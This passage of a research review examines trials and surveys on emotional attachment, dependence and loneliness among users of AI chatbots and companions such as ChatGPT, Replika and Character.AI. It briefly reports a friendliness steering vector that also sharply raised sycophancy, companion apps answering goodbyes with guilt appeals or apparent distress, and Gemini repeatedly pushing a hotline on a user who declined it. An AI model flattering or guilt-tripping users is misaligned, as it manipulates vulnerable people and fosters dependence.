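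The participants imagined having mixed-reality glasses, which make digital figures appear in the wearer's real surroundings. For three weeks they kept a diary of moments when they used their companion or would have liked it there, often with a photograph. In most cases the researchers then used an image generator to add the companion to the photographs, and interviewed participants about the results. Nobody used a working version of the companion, so the study records predictions and does not measure the effects of giving a companion a body.

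Most participants hoped a body would make the companion feel present. They imagined it keeping them company in the bedroom, walking with them in a park or witnessing a public event. One thought a visible companion would make him feel more accountable. Several expected gestures and facial expressions to make it easier to understand. The body did not have to be human, and one woman pictured a ball of blue flame that would pulse as it talked.

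The same presence could become intrusive. Participants worried that a visible companion would distract them while cooking or driving, and some wanted it to become just a voice at those times. One woman feared that a companion could approach her silently, and wanted to hear its footsteps. She was happy to message it from the bath but did not want its body in the bathroom. An avatar on a phone would cause fewer of these problems because it does not share the user's space.

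Some participants also thought that a body would leave less to the imagination. Users can picture a voice-only companion however they like, while an avatar has one face and a limited set of movements. One of Wen and colleagues' participants liked the voice-only agent for a similar reason. If many users feel this way, a more detailed body could weaken a bond that depends partly on what they imagine.

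Their fears about dependence were more serious. One man thought that people who hear only a voice stay aware that they are not talking to a human, whereas a body might convince them that they no longer need human help. Another participant expected people to confide in the companion instead of those around them. A third thought she would want to see others less, which would be social displacement. Others saw possible benefits, such as practice for people who find socialising difficult.

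People evidently don't need an AI to have a body to become close to it. Several of the participants had become close to an AI, including one who was in a romantic relationship with one, although they used only general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people usually use without a body. A body could still strengthen such a bond, but it is doubtful that limiting an AI to voice or text protects people from dependence.

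Some participants expected that a body would also make the relationship more exclusive. One said that switching to another AI might feel "a bit like cheating". Another, who was in a romantic relationship with the Grok companion Ani, thought that dating a person or a second companion would damage it, but saw no problem in asking another AI for advice on a thesis. He also suspected that real partners would seem flawed by comparison, because they expect consideration in return.

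Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently to a working system, and that details of the images, such as the companion's size or clothes, could have influenced the answers. The interviewers asked participants to rank a list of risks that included dependence, so the interviews do not show how often users worry about it unprompted. The participants already had unusually close relationships with AI, and new users might find a life-sized companion odd.

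People can also misjudge how they will feel about a technology after months of use, as the disappointment with Karotz showed. Companion users know their companions well but have never lived with one that has a body.

Several of Chen and colleagues' participants expected to confide more in a companion they could see, and the students with the robot did disclose more over time, although the robot also had a voice. Some expected to trust an embodied companion more, but people in the avatar experiment trusted the unnamed woman no more than the text chatbot. Neither the robot study nor the avatar experiment measured emotional dependence or exclusivity, so the fears that Chen and colleagues' participants had about them remain untested.

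## The same chatbot with a more human voice or manner

The students who had the robot Blossom got both a voice and a moving body, so either could explain why they confided more. Two large trials in 2025 tested chatbots without a body. In one, researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave people ChatGPT either as text or with one of two speaking styles. In the other, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute adjusted how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users. Each trial lasted four weeks, and the smaller one ended with 981 people, while the Blossom comparison had 26.

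### ChatGPT as text or with a voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Both voices ran on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which takes in and produces speech without converting it to text in between. Written instructions made the neutral voice professional and emotionally distant, and made the engaging voice's personality more engaging than ChatGPT's usual one. Comparing the two voices therefore tests the effect of manner, while comparing either voice with text tests the combined effect of speech and manner.

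The researchers also assigned each person a kind of conversation. Some got a personal prompt every day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others got practical prompts, for example about budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report by the same team, describes the four main outcomes.

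| Outcome | Scale | First measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Socialising with other people | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | After one week |
| Problematic (compulsive or excessive) use | 1 to 5 | After one week |

The socialising questionnaire counts the relatives and friends a person hears from and can turn to, so it is only a rough measure of time spent with people.

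Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Across all groups, people were less lonely but socialised less by the end of the month. No group went without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused these changes.

With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison between two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect of voice within a month, but it could have missed a small one. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and if people who disliked a particular voice were more likely to leave, the remaining groups were no longer alike. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that developed in the first few days would count as part of a person's starting score.

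Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to find emotional cues in the conversations, such as the chatbot asking personal questions or using pet names. The engaging voice produced more of these cues than the neutral voice, as intended, but the text chatbot produced the most. Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a classifier, which could explain part of this difference. Still, the text group may have received warmer wording that made up for the missing voice. Users did not show more emotional cues themselves in response to the engaging voice. Hamada and Gu conclude from the trial that researchers should study how human-like a voice is separately from how its users change.

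### Why adjusting for time spent changes the results

The early analysis that Phang and colleagues published in April 2025 was more favourable to voice. After controlling for time spent using the chatbot, they found that users of either voice were less lonely than text users and reported less emotional dependence and problematic use. With heavy use, the neutral voice lost its advantage, and its users socialised less and had more problematic use than text users. The revised paper by Fang and colleagues, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

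A comparison that adjusts for time spent can give a different answer from one that doesn't. As an invented example, suppose voice users score 0.1 points lower on emotional dependence than text users who spend the same time with the chatbot. Suppose also that voice users spend ten minutes a day longer with it, and that each extra minute goes with a score 0.01 points higher. Then:

overall difference = −0.1 + (10 × 0.01) = 0

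Voice would look helpful in a comparison of people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, but would make no difference overall. Random assignment supports only the overall comparison. Participants chose how long to talk after they knew their mode, so adjusting for time creates the same problem that Hamada and Gu describe with avatars. An hour of speech may also contain more or less conversation than an hour of typing, because people exchange messages at different rates in the two modes.

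Longer use was associated with worse outcomes, whichever version people had. Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten equal groups by total use. Among the heaviest users, socialising fell during the trial, while emotional dependence and problematic use rose. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic, so a lively voice may keep a few people talking. But the top tenth was only about 98 people, spread over nine conditions.

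The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Most participants used the chatbot little more than the minimum, and a few used it far more. Events in the heavy users' lives could explain both their heavy use and their worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it reported more dependence, but dependence could just as well increase trust.

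Among people who started with high scores for dependence and problematic use, both scores fell more with the engaging voice than with text, which suggests a possible benefit. This was one of many comparisons, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Voice users outside the trial

Phang and colleagues also studied people who were using ChatGPT for their own purposes. They used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues, so nobody had to read private conversations. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

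Spoken conversations may have had more emotional cues simply because people who want an emotional conversation prefer to speak. A more human-sounding voice is probably not the main reason. Conversations in ChatGPT's older voice mode, which turned speech into text and read the reply aloud, had slightly more emotional cues than those in the newer Advanced Voice Mode. In the trial, where the researchers chose the mode, the text chatbot used the most emotional language.

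The main analysis covered more than three million conversations and compared a random sample of Advanced Voice users with "power users", who had ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Power users' conversations had more emotional cues of every kind, but a small group accounted for much of the difference. For most of the roughly 6,000 power users who talked mainly in English, classifiers rarely or never detected a given cue. They detected it regularly for the top tenth and, for a few people, in more than half of their conversations.

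Most heavy users' emotional cues stayed level or became less frequent over the three-month study, but a small number of users showed a rise. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in people's lives caused these increases. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than other voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

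A trial that averages over everyone can easily miss an effect on such a small group. If an engaging voice raised dependence by half a standard deviation in one person out of 20 and did nothing to the others, the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations, too little for a trial of 981 people to detect.

### Adjusting a chatbot's friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's manner over a wider range. At the friendly end, which they call relationship-seeking, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences, gradually revealed more about itself and showed an interest in the relationship. At the other end, it was formal and avoided any relationship.

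Companies often set a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but users can get around these by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues changed the numbers inside the model instead. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers used nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one detached, to find a pattern that makes friendly replies more likely when they add it at a particular layer, and detached replies more likely when they subtract it. This pattern is called a steering vector:

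adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The trial used five doses, written as λ (lambda): −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0, the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaved as usual.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering dose increased, and its replies remained coherent. Kirk and colleagues also simulated users who asked the model to change its style, for example to act more like a tool. These requests shifted models whose style was set by written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

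The vector changed the chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its friendliness. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, doses slightly outside the trial's range. People may therefore have responded partly to the chatbot agreeing with them more.

The trial recruited 2,028 adults who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, with about 400 people at each dose. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started the trial completed it, and dropout did not differ between the groups, so this comparison is more reliable than the one between ChatGPT's modes.

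### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the distinction between liking and wanting from addiction research. Liking is how pleasant an experience is, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a long-time smoker may crave a cigarette and hardly enjoy it. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about how sad people were that the week's conversations were over.

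The table compares the two friendly doses with the two cold ones. All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Friendly minus cold, average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap did not reliably change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with friendly chatbots |
| Sadness that conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with friendly chatbots |
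| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Users rated the friendly chatbots 0.17 points less engaging with each session and the cold ones 0.19 points more engaging, so the gap between them narrowed. A company that tested the two styles for a day would therefore overestimate how much users will prefer the friendly one a month later. In Laura's trial, by contrast, the difference in users' bond with the warm and reserved versions had not shrunk after a month.

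There is good evidence that friendly chatbots left people sadder at parting, but weaker evidence that this difference grew. Across all doses, sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, though most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Each unit of friendliness added 0.61 points a week to the rise (p = 0.045). The average friendly and cold doses were 1.5 units apart, so the gap in sadness between them widened by about 0.9 points a week, or less than three points between the first week and the last. The chatbot also discussed with participants each week whether they wanted to continue the study, which may have drawn their attention to parting.

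The researchers also used saying goodbye as a behavioural test of attachment. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The rate was highest for moderately friendly chatbots, but friendly and cold chatbots did not differ significantly on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Some may just have been polite. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session with the chatbot, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the month of contact may not be the only reason for this difference.

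Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at +0.5, and people reacted less well to the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, although people may have disliked exaggerated emotion or flattery for reasons unrelated to how human the chatbot seemed. They also scored the friendliness of 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their own at +0.28, fairly close to the peak.

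Kirk and colleagues estimated how much each person's liking and wanting of the chatbot changed over time, because averages cannot show whether the same people liked it less and wanted it more. Liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of participants, and both rose in 45%. For about every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person came to like it less but want it more. The difference was one extra person in every 11 between friendly chatbots that had personal conversations and cold chatbots that discussed policy.

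Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as a sign of dependency, but it is much milder than emotional dependence. It includes people whose liking fell only slightly, and people can show it without distress or harm in daily life. Ratings of friendly chatbots also started higher, so they had more room to fall.

The topic of conversation also affected attachment. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than people who discussed policy, and their interest in future AI companionship was 7.5 points higher. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026), a later paper on the ChatGPT trial, also concludes that emotional support from AI can change the preferences of people who did not choose it.

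People clearly noticed when the chatbot had a memory, but it did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful. This is surprising, given how often users of Mitsuku and other agents complained about forgetting. Friendly chatbots without a memory seemed to remember more than cold ones, by 13 points. A warm manner may hide forgetting in short conversations over a month, though perhaps not when someone has told a companion about a serious illness.

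### Psychological health and beliefs after a month

Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and contact with other people). People who used friendly chatbots and people who used cold ones differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small average effect within a month. Friendly chatbots slightly improved people's mood during a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also faded with repetition.

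People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, far below what counts as a small effect. To see whether personal conversations were harmful or just less helpful, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. Compared with that group, emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations better after a month of policy conversations and about the same after a month of personal ones. They therefore suggest that the personal conversations did no harm but lacked the benefit of the policy ones. The evidence for this is weak, because people who signed up for a month may differ from those who signed up for a day. The printed confidence interval for the policy result, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on 0.09, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

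Friendliness had a larger effect on how people saw the chatbot. On a scale from tool to friend, friendly chatbots scored 14.5 points closer to friend, although the average user still considered the chatbot more a tool than a friend. This view formed within the first week and then stayed stable. By the end, people with friendly chatbots also scored 4.9 points higher on the belief that AI systems in general are really conscious. A single session had no such effect a month later.

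### Why manner affected attachment and voice did not

| | ChatGPT trial | Relationship-seeking trial |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Five levels from cold to friendly |
| Amount of use | At least five minutes a day, with no upper limit set | Five to ten minutes every weekday |
| Attachment or dependence | No significant effect on emotional dependence | More attachment with friendly chatbots |
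| Wellbeing | No significant effect on loneliness or socialising | No significant effect on emotional or social health |

The results for attachment are compatible, because the ChatGPT trial's main outcomes included emotional dependence but not sadness at parting. The relationship-seeking trial also had twice as many people and compared friendly chatbots with deliberately cold ones. ChatGPT's text version was already warm, so a voice could add less. A fairer test would use the same words for everyone, with only some people hearing them spoken.

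The two trials agree on wellbeing, but both studied general populations, so they show little about people who are already isolated or in crisis.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, add that people may talk differently to a chatbot when they have to follow a schedule and know that researchers are keeping the conversations. The schedule particularly limits what Kirk and colleagues' trial can show about wanting, because participants could not act on a growing wish for contact by talking for hours, as some ChatGPT users did. The trial therefore cannot show whether those who grew sadder at parting would have become heavy users.

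## Replika over three weeks: a randomised trial and the growth of attachment

Neither of these trials used a companion app. Many people who download one are already looking for company, so they may differ from other people before their first conversation. Guingrich and Graziano avoided this problem by recruiting adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and choosing at random who would use Replika.

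Participants typed to their Replika, a companion with an animated avatar and a diary, through the app or website. They could talk about anything. They saw advertisements for a paid subscription and collected small rewards for regular use. The researchers asked them not to share sensitive or identifying details, which may have made some conversations less personal than those of ordinary users. The trial did not vary Replika's avatar or memory.

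The comparison group played Wordle, Connections and a mini crossword on the *New York Times* app or website. Like Replika, these games involve typing on one's own, offer something new each day and advertise a subscription. The comparison therefore controls for a daily routine on a screen, but not for writing about oneself.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Participants did their task for at least ten minutes a day, uploaded screenshots as proof and answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Of the 183 who enrolled, 155 finished (78 with Replika and 77 with the games). Both groups did the task on about 6.6 days a week, so skipped sessions cannot explain the results.

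The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, an 18-item measure of satisfaction with friends, family and community. They gave similar answers when asked whether the task had helped or harmed their social interactions and close relationships. With this many people, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The trial is therefore evidence against a medium-sized average effect within three weeks, but it could have missed a small one.

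The one difference was that Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the game players on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49). Replika may have briefly made people want more contact instead of satisfying that wish. But the difference had gone by day 21, and the surveys allowed about 18 comparisons between the groups, of which one would probably reach significance by chance.

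Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the respondents in the Replika group, 22% had used the chatbot since the trial ended, while 62% of those in the games group had kept playing. Six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games. But these participants were assigned to Replika, and someone who chose it while lonely might find it harder to stop.

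### Wanting company, seeing a mind and feeling an effect

Replika's effects could differ between users in ways the average doesn't show. Guingrich and Graziano's main claim is that users who wanted social connection felt a larger effect because they anthropomorphised the chatbot more.

The researchers measured participants' wish for connection on day 1, before participants knew their task. In later surveys, Replika users answered 22 questions about whether the chatbot could feel pain or love, was conscious, could plan and remember, and seemed human-like. People who had wanted connection more on day 1 attributed more of these qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism (0.03). Wanting company, and not simply lacking it, may lead people to see a mind in a chatbot.

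To measure felt effects, the researchers asked how harmful or helpful Replika had been for people's social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends. Answers ran from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. The main score ignores direction:

felt impact = |rating − 4|, averaged over the two questions

Someone who answers 2 and someone who answers 6 both score 2. Anthropomorphism correlated with this score at 0.52. In the original ratings, people who anthropomorphised Replika more reported more helpful effects, with correlations of 0.61 on day 7 and 0.71 on day 21.

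The table shows the estimates from the mediation analysis, which Guingrich and Graziano ran separately for each group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for connection → anthropomorphism | 0.54* | 0.08 |
| Anthropomorphism → felt impact | 0.30* | 0.31* |
| Indirect effect (the two links multiplied) | 0.16* | 0.02 |
| Direct effect of the wish for connection | 0.13 | 0.16 |

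In the Replika group, the indirect effect accounts for a little over half of the total association between wanting connection and felt impact. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.33.

Guingrich and Graziano randomised only who used Replika, not the factors in either link. People reported their wish for connection before using Replika, so Replika cannot have caused it, but something else could explain why the wish and anthropomorphism go together. For example, people's general attitudes to AI also predicted how much they anthropomorphised Replika.

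The link from anthropomorphism to felt impact is even weaker evidence, because both measures came from the same surveys. Someone who enjoys Replika may rate it generously on everything. The effect could also run the other way, if Replika's advice helps someone make up with a sister and the chatbot then seems wiser. Some people who played the word games attributed mental qualities to them too, perhaps as if to an opponent, and those players also reported a larger social impact. The link was as strong for the games as for Replika (0.31 against 0.30), so it may reflect how people fill in questionnaires more than anything about human-like agents.

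Random assignment does help in comparing the groups. Because they were alike on average at the start, the gap between 0.54 and 0.08 suggests that Replika, unlike a crossword, gives people who want connection an opportunity to see a mind in it. Guingrich and Graziano report no direct test of this gap. To test the whole chain, researchers would have to vary anthropomorphism itself, for example by giving half the users a Replika that claims to have feelings and the other half one that denies having them.

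People who anthropomorphised Replika more did not score differently on the social health scale, even though they believed the chatbot had helped. The 31 users whom the researchers classed as vulnerable, based on loneliness, low self-esteem and similar measures, did not report a larger impact than the other 47.

### Five weeks of seeking emotional support

The Replika trial recorded whether people kept using the chatbot but did not measure how attached they felt. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured this weekly for five weeks. In the summer of 2024, the researchers encouraged 89 people to use an assigned chatbot for emotional and social purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The active group was divided almost equally between ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini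 and Pi, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. Everyone in this group typed rather than using voice.

The suggested topics included money worries, difficult relationships and physical symptoms. Another suggestion was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. The study therefore varied how much people used AI and what for, not how human-like it was. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions, and recruited lonelier people, hoping to see larger effects.

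Participants rated their agreement with the statement that they felt attached to the chatbot, from 1 to 5. These ratings rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the other group, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 64). The percentages are large partly because ratings started low, and a move from 1 to 2 is a rise of 100%. The average rating was still 2.58, on the disagreeing side of the scale. By the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached.

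This was one of 20 measures, and its p-value of 0.035 would not remain significant after a strict correction for that many. The groups also answered slightly different questions. Active users rated their assigned chatbot, while the others rated AI agents in general, and people can more easily feel attached to a specific chatbot such as ChatGPT than to a whole category. The active group's lead did not grow reliably from week to week, so it may have appeared early. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at parting rose over the month, and did so faster with friendlier chatbots.

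Dependence on AI, including signs such as excessive use and discomfort without it, did not rise more in the active group (difference −0.7 points, interval −12 to 10). Liking for other people's company also did not change reliably more in either group. Attachment can evidently increase for a month without a measurable rise in dependence, though a longer study might find otherwise. People who were already frequent AI users became attached more slowly than occasional users, but their discomfort when they could not use it increased more.

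Users whose chatbot came to seem more human also tended to become more attached (a correlation of 0.43). This fits the Replika results, but the cause is uncertain here too. Of the 45 active users whose attachment rose, 21 denied having developed an emotional attachment, for reasons such as the chatbot's unnatural style, its text-only form and the lack of shared experiences. Some may have meant a practical attachment, like that to a useful notebook, rather than an emotional one.

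Encouraging people to seek emotional support affected more than their attachment ratings. At the end, 32.6% of active users and 8.3% of the others agreed that AI was a primary source of mental health and emotional support for them. They mentioned that it was always available, did not judge and spared them the embarrassment of an appointment. Much of this gap may reflect five weeks of following instructions, and nobody checked whether it lasted after the study. Still, the result shows that people can readily take up the habit when someone suggests it.

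Five active users agreed that AI had made their mental health problems worse. One described telling Gemini about depression and repeatedly getting a suicide hotline number, despite insisting that it was not needed. On average, active users disagreed that AI had worsened their mental health, but less firmly than the others did (1.57 versus 1.22 out of 5). Another participant turned to ChatGPT in tears after a fight with a partner, felt that it had prevented something worse, and cried again when saying goodbye to it at the end.

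Active users also became more comfortable asking AI for help with stress, health and personal problems. They did not become more comfortable with it as a companion, even though companionship was among the suggested uses.

### From perceived agency to attachment

These participants were mostly new to emotional conversations with AI. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, began with people who already had a companion. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, another popular companion app, and proposed that attachment develops through a chain:

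perceived agency → parasocial interaction → engagement → attachment

Perceived agency is the impression that the companion can think, remember, plan and communicate. According to the model, someone who has this impression starts to feel at ease with the companion, as with a friend. They then put more thought and feeling into the conversations, and this engagement makes them more attached. The questionnaire on parasocial interaction measures the feeling of ease.

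For people's own companions, the indirect effect through all three links was 0.27. If the chain is right, a user who rates their companion's agency one standard deviation above average would be about a quarter of a standard deviation more attached as a result.

The survey gives little reason to prefer this chain to others. Hwang and colleagues measured seven impressions of the companion, four kinds of parasocial experience, six aspects of engagement and disclosure, and five psychological outcomes. These combine into 840 possible chains, and all were significant except those involving how positive people's disclosures were. The most likely reason is that people who like their companion give high ratings throughout. About half of the chains remained significant when the researchers reversed the two middle steps. They acknowledge that the data show associations but can't establish causes.

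The researchers singled out agency, parasocial interaction and engagement because these still predicted the next step after adjustment for competing measures. However, willingness to disclose personal matters predicted people's attachment to their own companions more strongly (coefficient 0.47) than engagement did (0.21).

Hwang and colleagues argue that researchers have overemphasised human-likeness, because agency predicted parasocial experience more consistently than their separate measure of anthropomorphism did. Their disagreement with Guingrich and Graziano is partly about definitions, since the latter counted agency as one of four parts of anthropomorphism, along with feelings, consciousness and general human-likeness. Both studies suggest that the mind people perceive in an agent is closely tied to how they relate to it, but neither tested a face or voice.

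### Feelings that carry over to a new chatbot

Hwang and colleagues then invited some of these users to talk to Study Bot, a chatbot they had not used before, once a week for four weeks. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with short instructions to act as an AI companion and listen. It had a plain text window and a record of earlier sessions, but no avatar or invented personality. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

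| | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 303 | 110 | 95 | 91 | 84 |
| Attachment | 4.84 | 4.63 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 3.98 | 3.23 | 3.04 | 3.28 | 3.37 |
| Expected distress without it | 3.50 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.94 |

After one conversation, people were almost as attached to Study Bot as to their own companions. Their attachment dipped in the second week, then returned to its starting level. One chat is hardly enough to form a bond with a particular chatbot, so people seem to have brought their feelings with them. People who rated their attachment to their own companion one point higher also rated their attachment to Study Bot about 0.7 points higher. They may have learned what to expect from a companion and expected the same from Study Bot, or they may just warm to chatbots easily.

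The recovery in the averages after week 2 may be partly due to dropout, as with Karotz. About a quarter of the participants left during the month, and Hwang and colleagues report that the less engaged were more likely to leave.

Some feelings did not carry over to Study Bot. Its intensity score, which covers whether the companion is irreplaceable, remained well below the level for people's own companions, as did the distress people expected if they lost access. Both are central to attachment, so people probably brought to Study Bot a general readiness to confide more than a full attachment. Reactions to Replika's 2023 update make it easier to judge whether companions of this kind inspire full attachment.

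Hwang and colleagues use their fitted curves to predict that most ratings of Study Bot would match people's ratings of their own companions after two to four more sessions. This is doubtful because a curve that bends upwards after week 2 keeps rising, so extending it further would imply that people soon become far more attached to Study Bot than to the companion they had chosen.

Existing users' feelings about their companion can carry over to a new avatar, which complicates experiments with them. If they like the new avatar at once, they may be responding to the companion they already have. Randomly assigning people to different agents reduces this problem, since each group brings similar feelings.

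### A supportive chatbot or another student

The Replika trial compared a chatbot with a solitary game, while Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, compared one with human company. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students sent daily messages to a chatbot called Sam or to a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

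Li's team designed Sam as an ideal friend who listens, validates feelings and takes pleasure in good news. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam also used emojis and had a memory, so it could ask about a barbecue mentioned three days earlier. Students messaged Sam or a human partner on Discord, and both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day.

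Only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end than at the start. Those who talked to Sam were about as lonely as the diary writers, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), an account from Li's university. Negative mood was lower after a chat with Sam than after a diary entry. Mood also improved after each conversation with Pepper, but this trial had a comparison group, which shows that the better mood after chats with Sam did not lead to less loneliness.

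Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot* that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which complicates the result. A student who has seen a partner's face may trust that person sooner, and may look forward to running into them on campus. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with someone the students had met, not with an anonymous person who wrote similar messages. Introducing the pairs online instead would show how much the meeting mattered.

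The researchers used a language model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam showed considerably more empathy and engagement than the human partners, so a lack of warmth does not explain its poorer result. Students, however, showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can also care for someone. The trial did not vary whether students could do this, and other explanations are just as plausible. For example, a fellow student may be homesick too, or can invite someone to a game night. About a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details.

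If giving care is what matters, a companion that expresses needs of its own might work better than Sam. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, warns that users could give such a companion care that would otherwise go to friends and family. Some companion apps already respond to a goodbye with guilt appeals or apparent distress, and users may stay because they feel responsible for the character.

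The chat rooms stayed open for another week after the first two. A third of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the diary writers. Whether a chatbot seems habit-forming depends a good deal on what researchers compare it with, since Sam held people's interest better than a diary but Replika held it worse than Wordle.

The same applies to loneliness. De Freitas describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Those experiments measured how lonely people felt at the time, and over a week of daily use the relief recurred but did not build up. He also cites a paper he co-wrote on a six-week trial, in which students given a wellbeing chatbot became less lonely than students given no app. Part of that benefit could have come from having a regular activity, since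 neither Replika nor Sam reduced loneliness more than another daily activity did.

Most of the students in Li's trial were not very lonely at the start, and they were surrounded by people their own age. A housebound person may not have a willing stranger to talk to every day, and the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation. The trial cannot show whether Sam would have helped such a person.

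## A year with Character.AI: companionship, time with people and wellbeing

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters created by themselves or others, such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. About 12 months later, the researchers reached 439 of the users again. The participants had already chosen a companion app, whereas trials often give a chatbot to people who would not have looked for one.

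The participants were American adults on Prolific who had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. About half had used it for over a year by the first survey, so the study missed the start of many of these relationships. It also missed people who tried the app and soon quit. The researchers compared heavier users with lighter ones, without assigning how much anyone used the app.

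### What the surveys measured

| Measure | What participants answered |
|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | Seven questions, including daily time on the app and whether chatbots were part of their routine |
| Companionship use | Their purpose in using chatbots, and a few keywords describing the relationship |
| Self-disclosure | Three statements about how easy it is to be open with a chatbot |
| Wellbeing | Six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support |
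| Time with people | One question about face-to-face contact in the past week (second survey only) |

The first three measure engagement, and they cover more than hours of use. One intensity question is whether people would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, which is closer to attachment. The self-disclosure questions measure how comfortable people are opening up, not what they have revealed.

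In the first survey, people chose one main purpose out of four, but a year later they rated each purpose separately. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had a language model sort the keywords, which they had collected in the same way both times.

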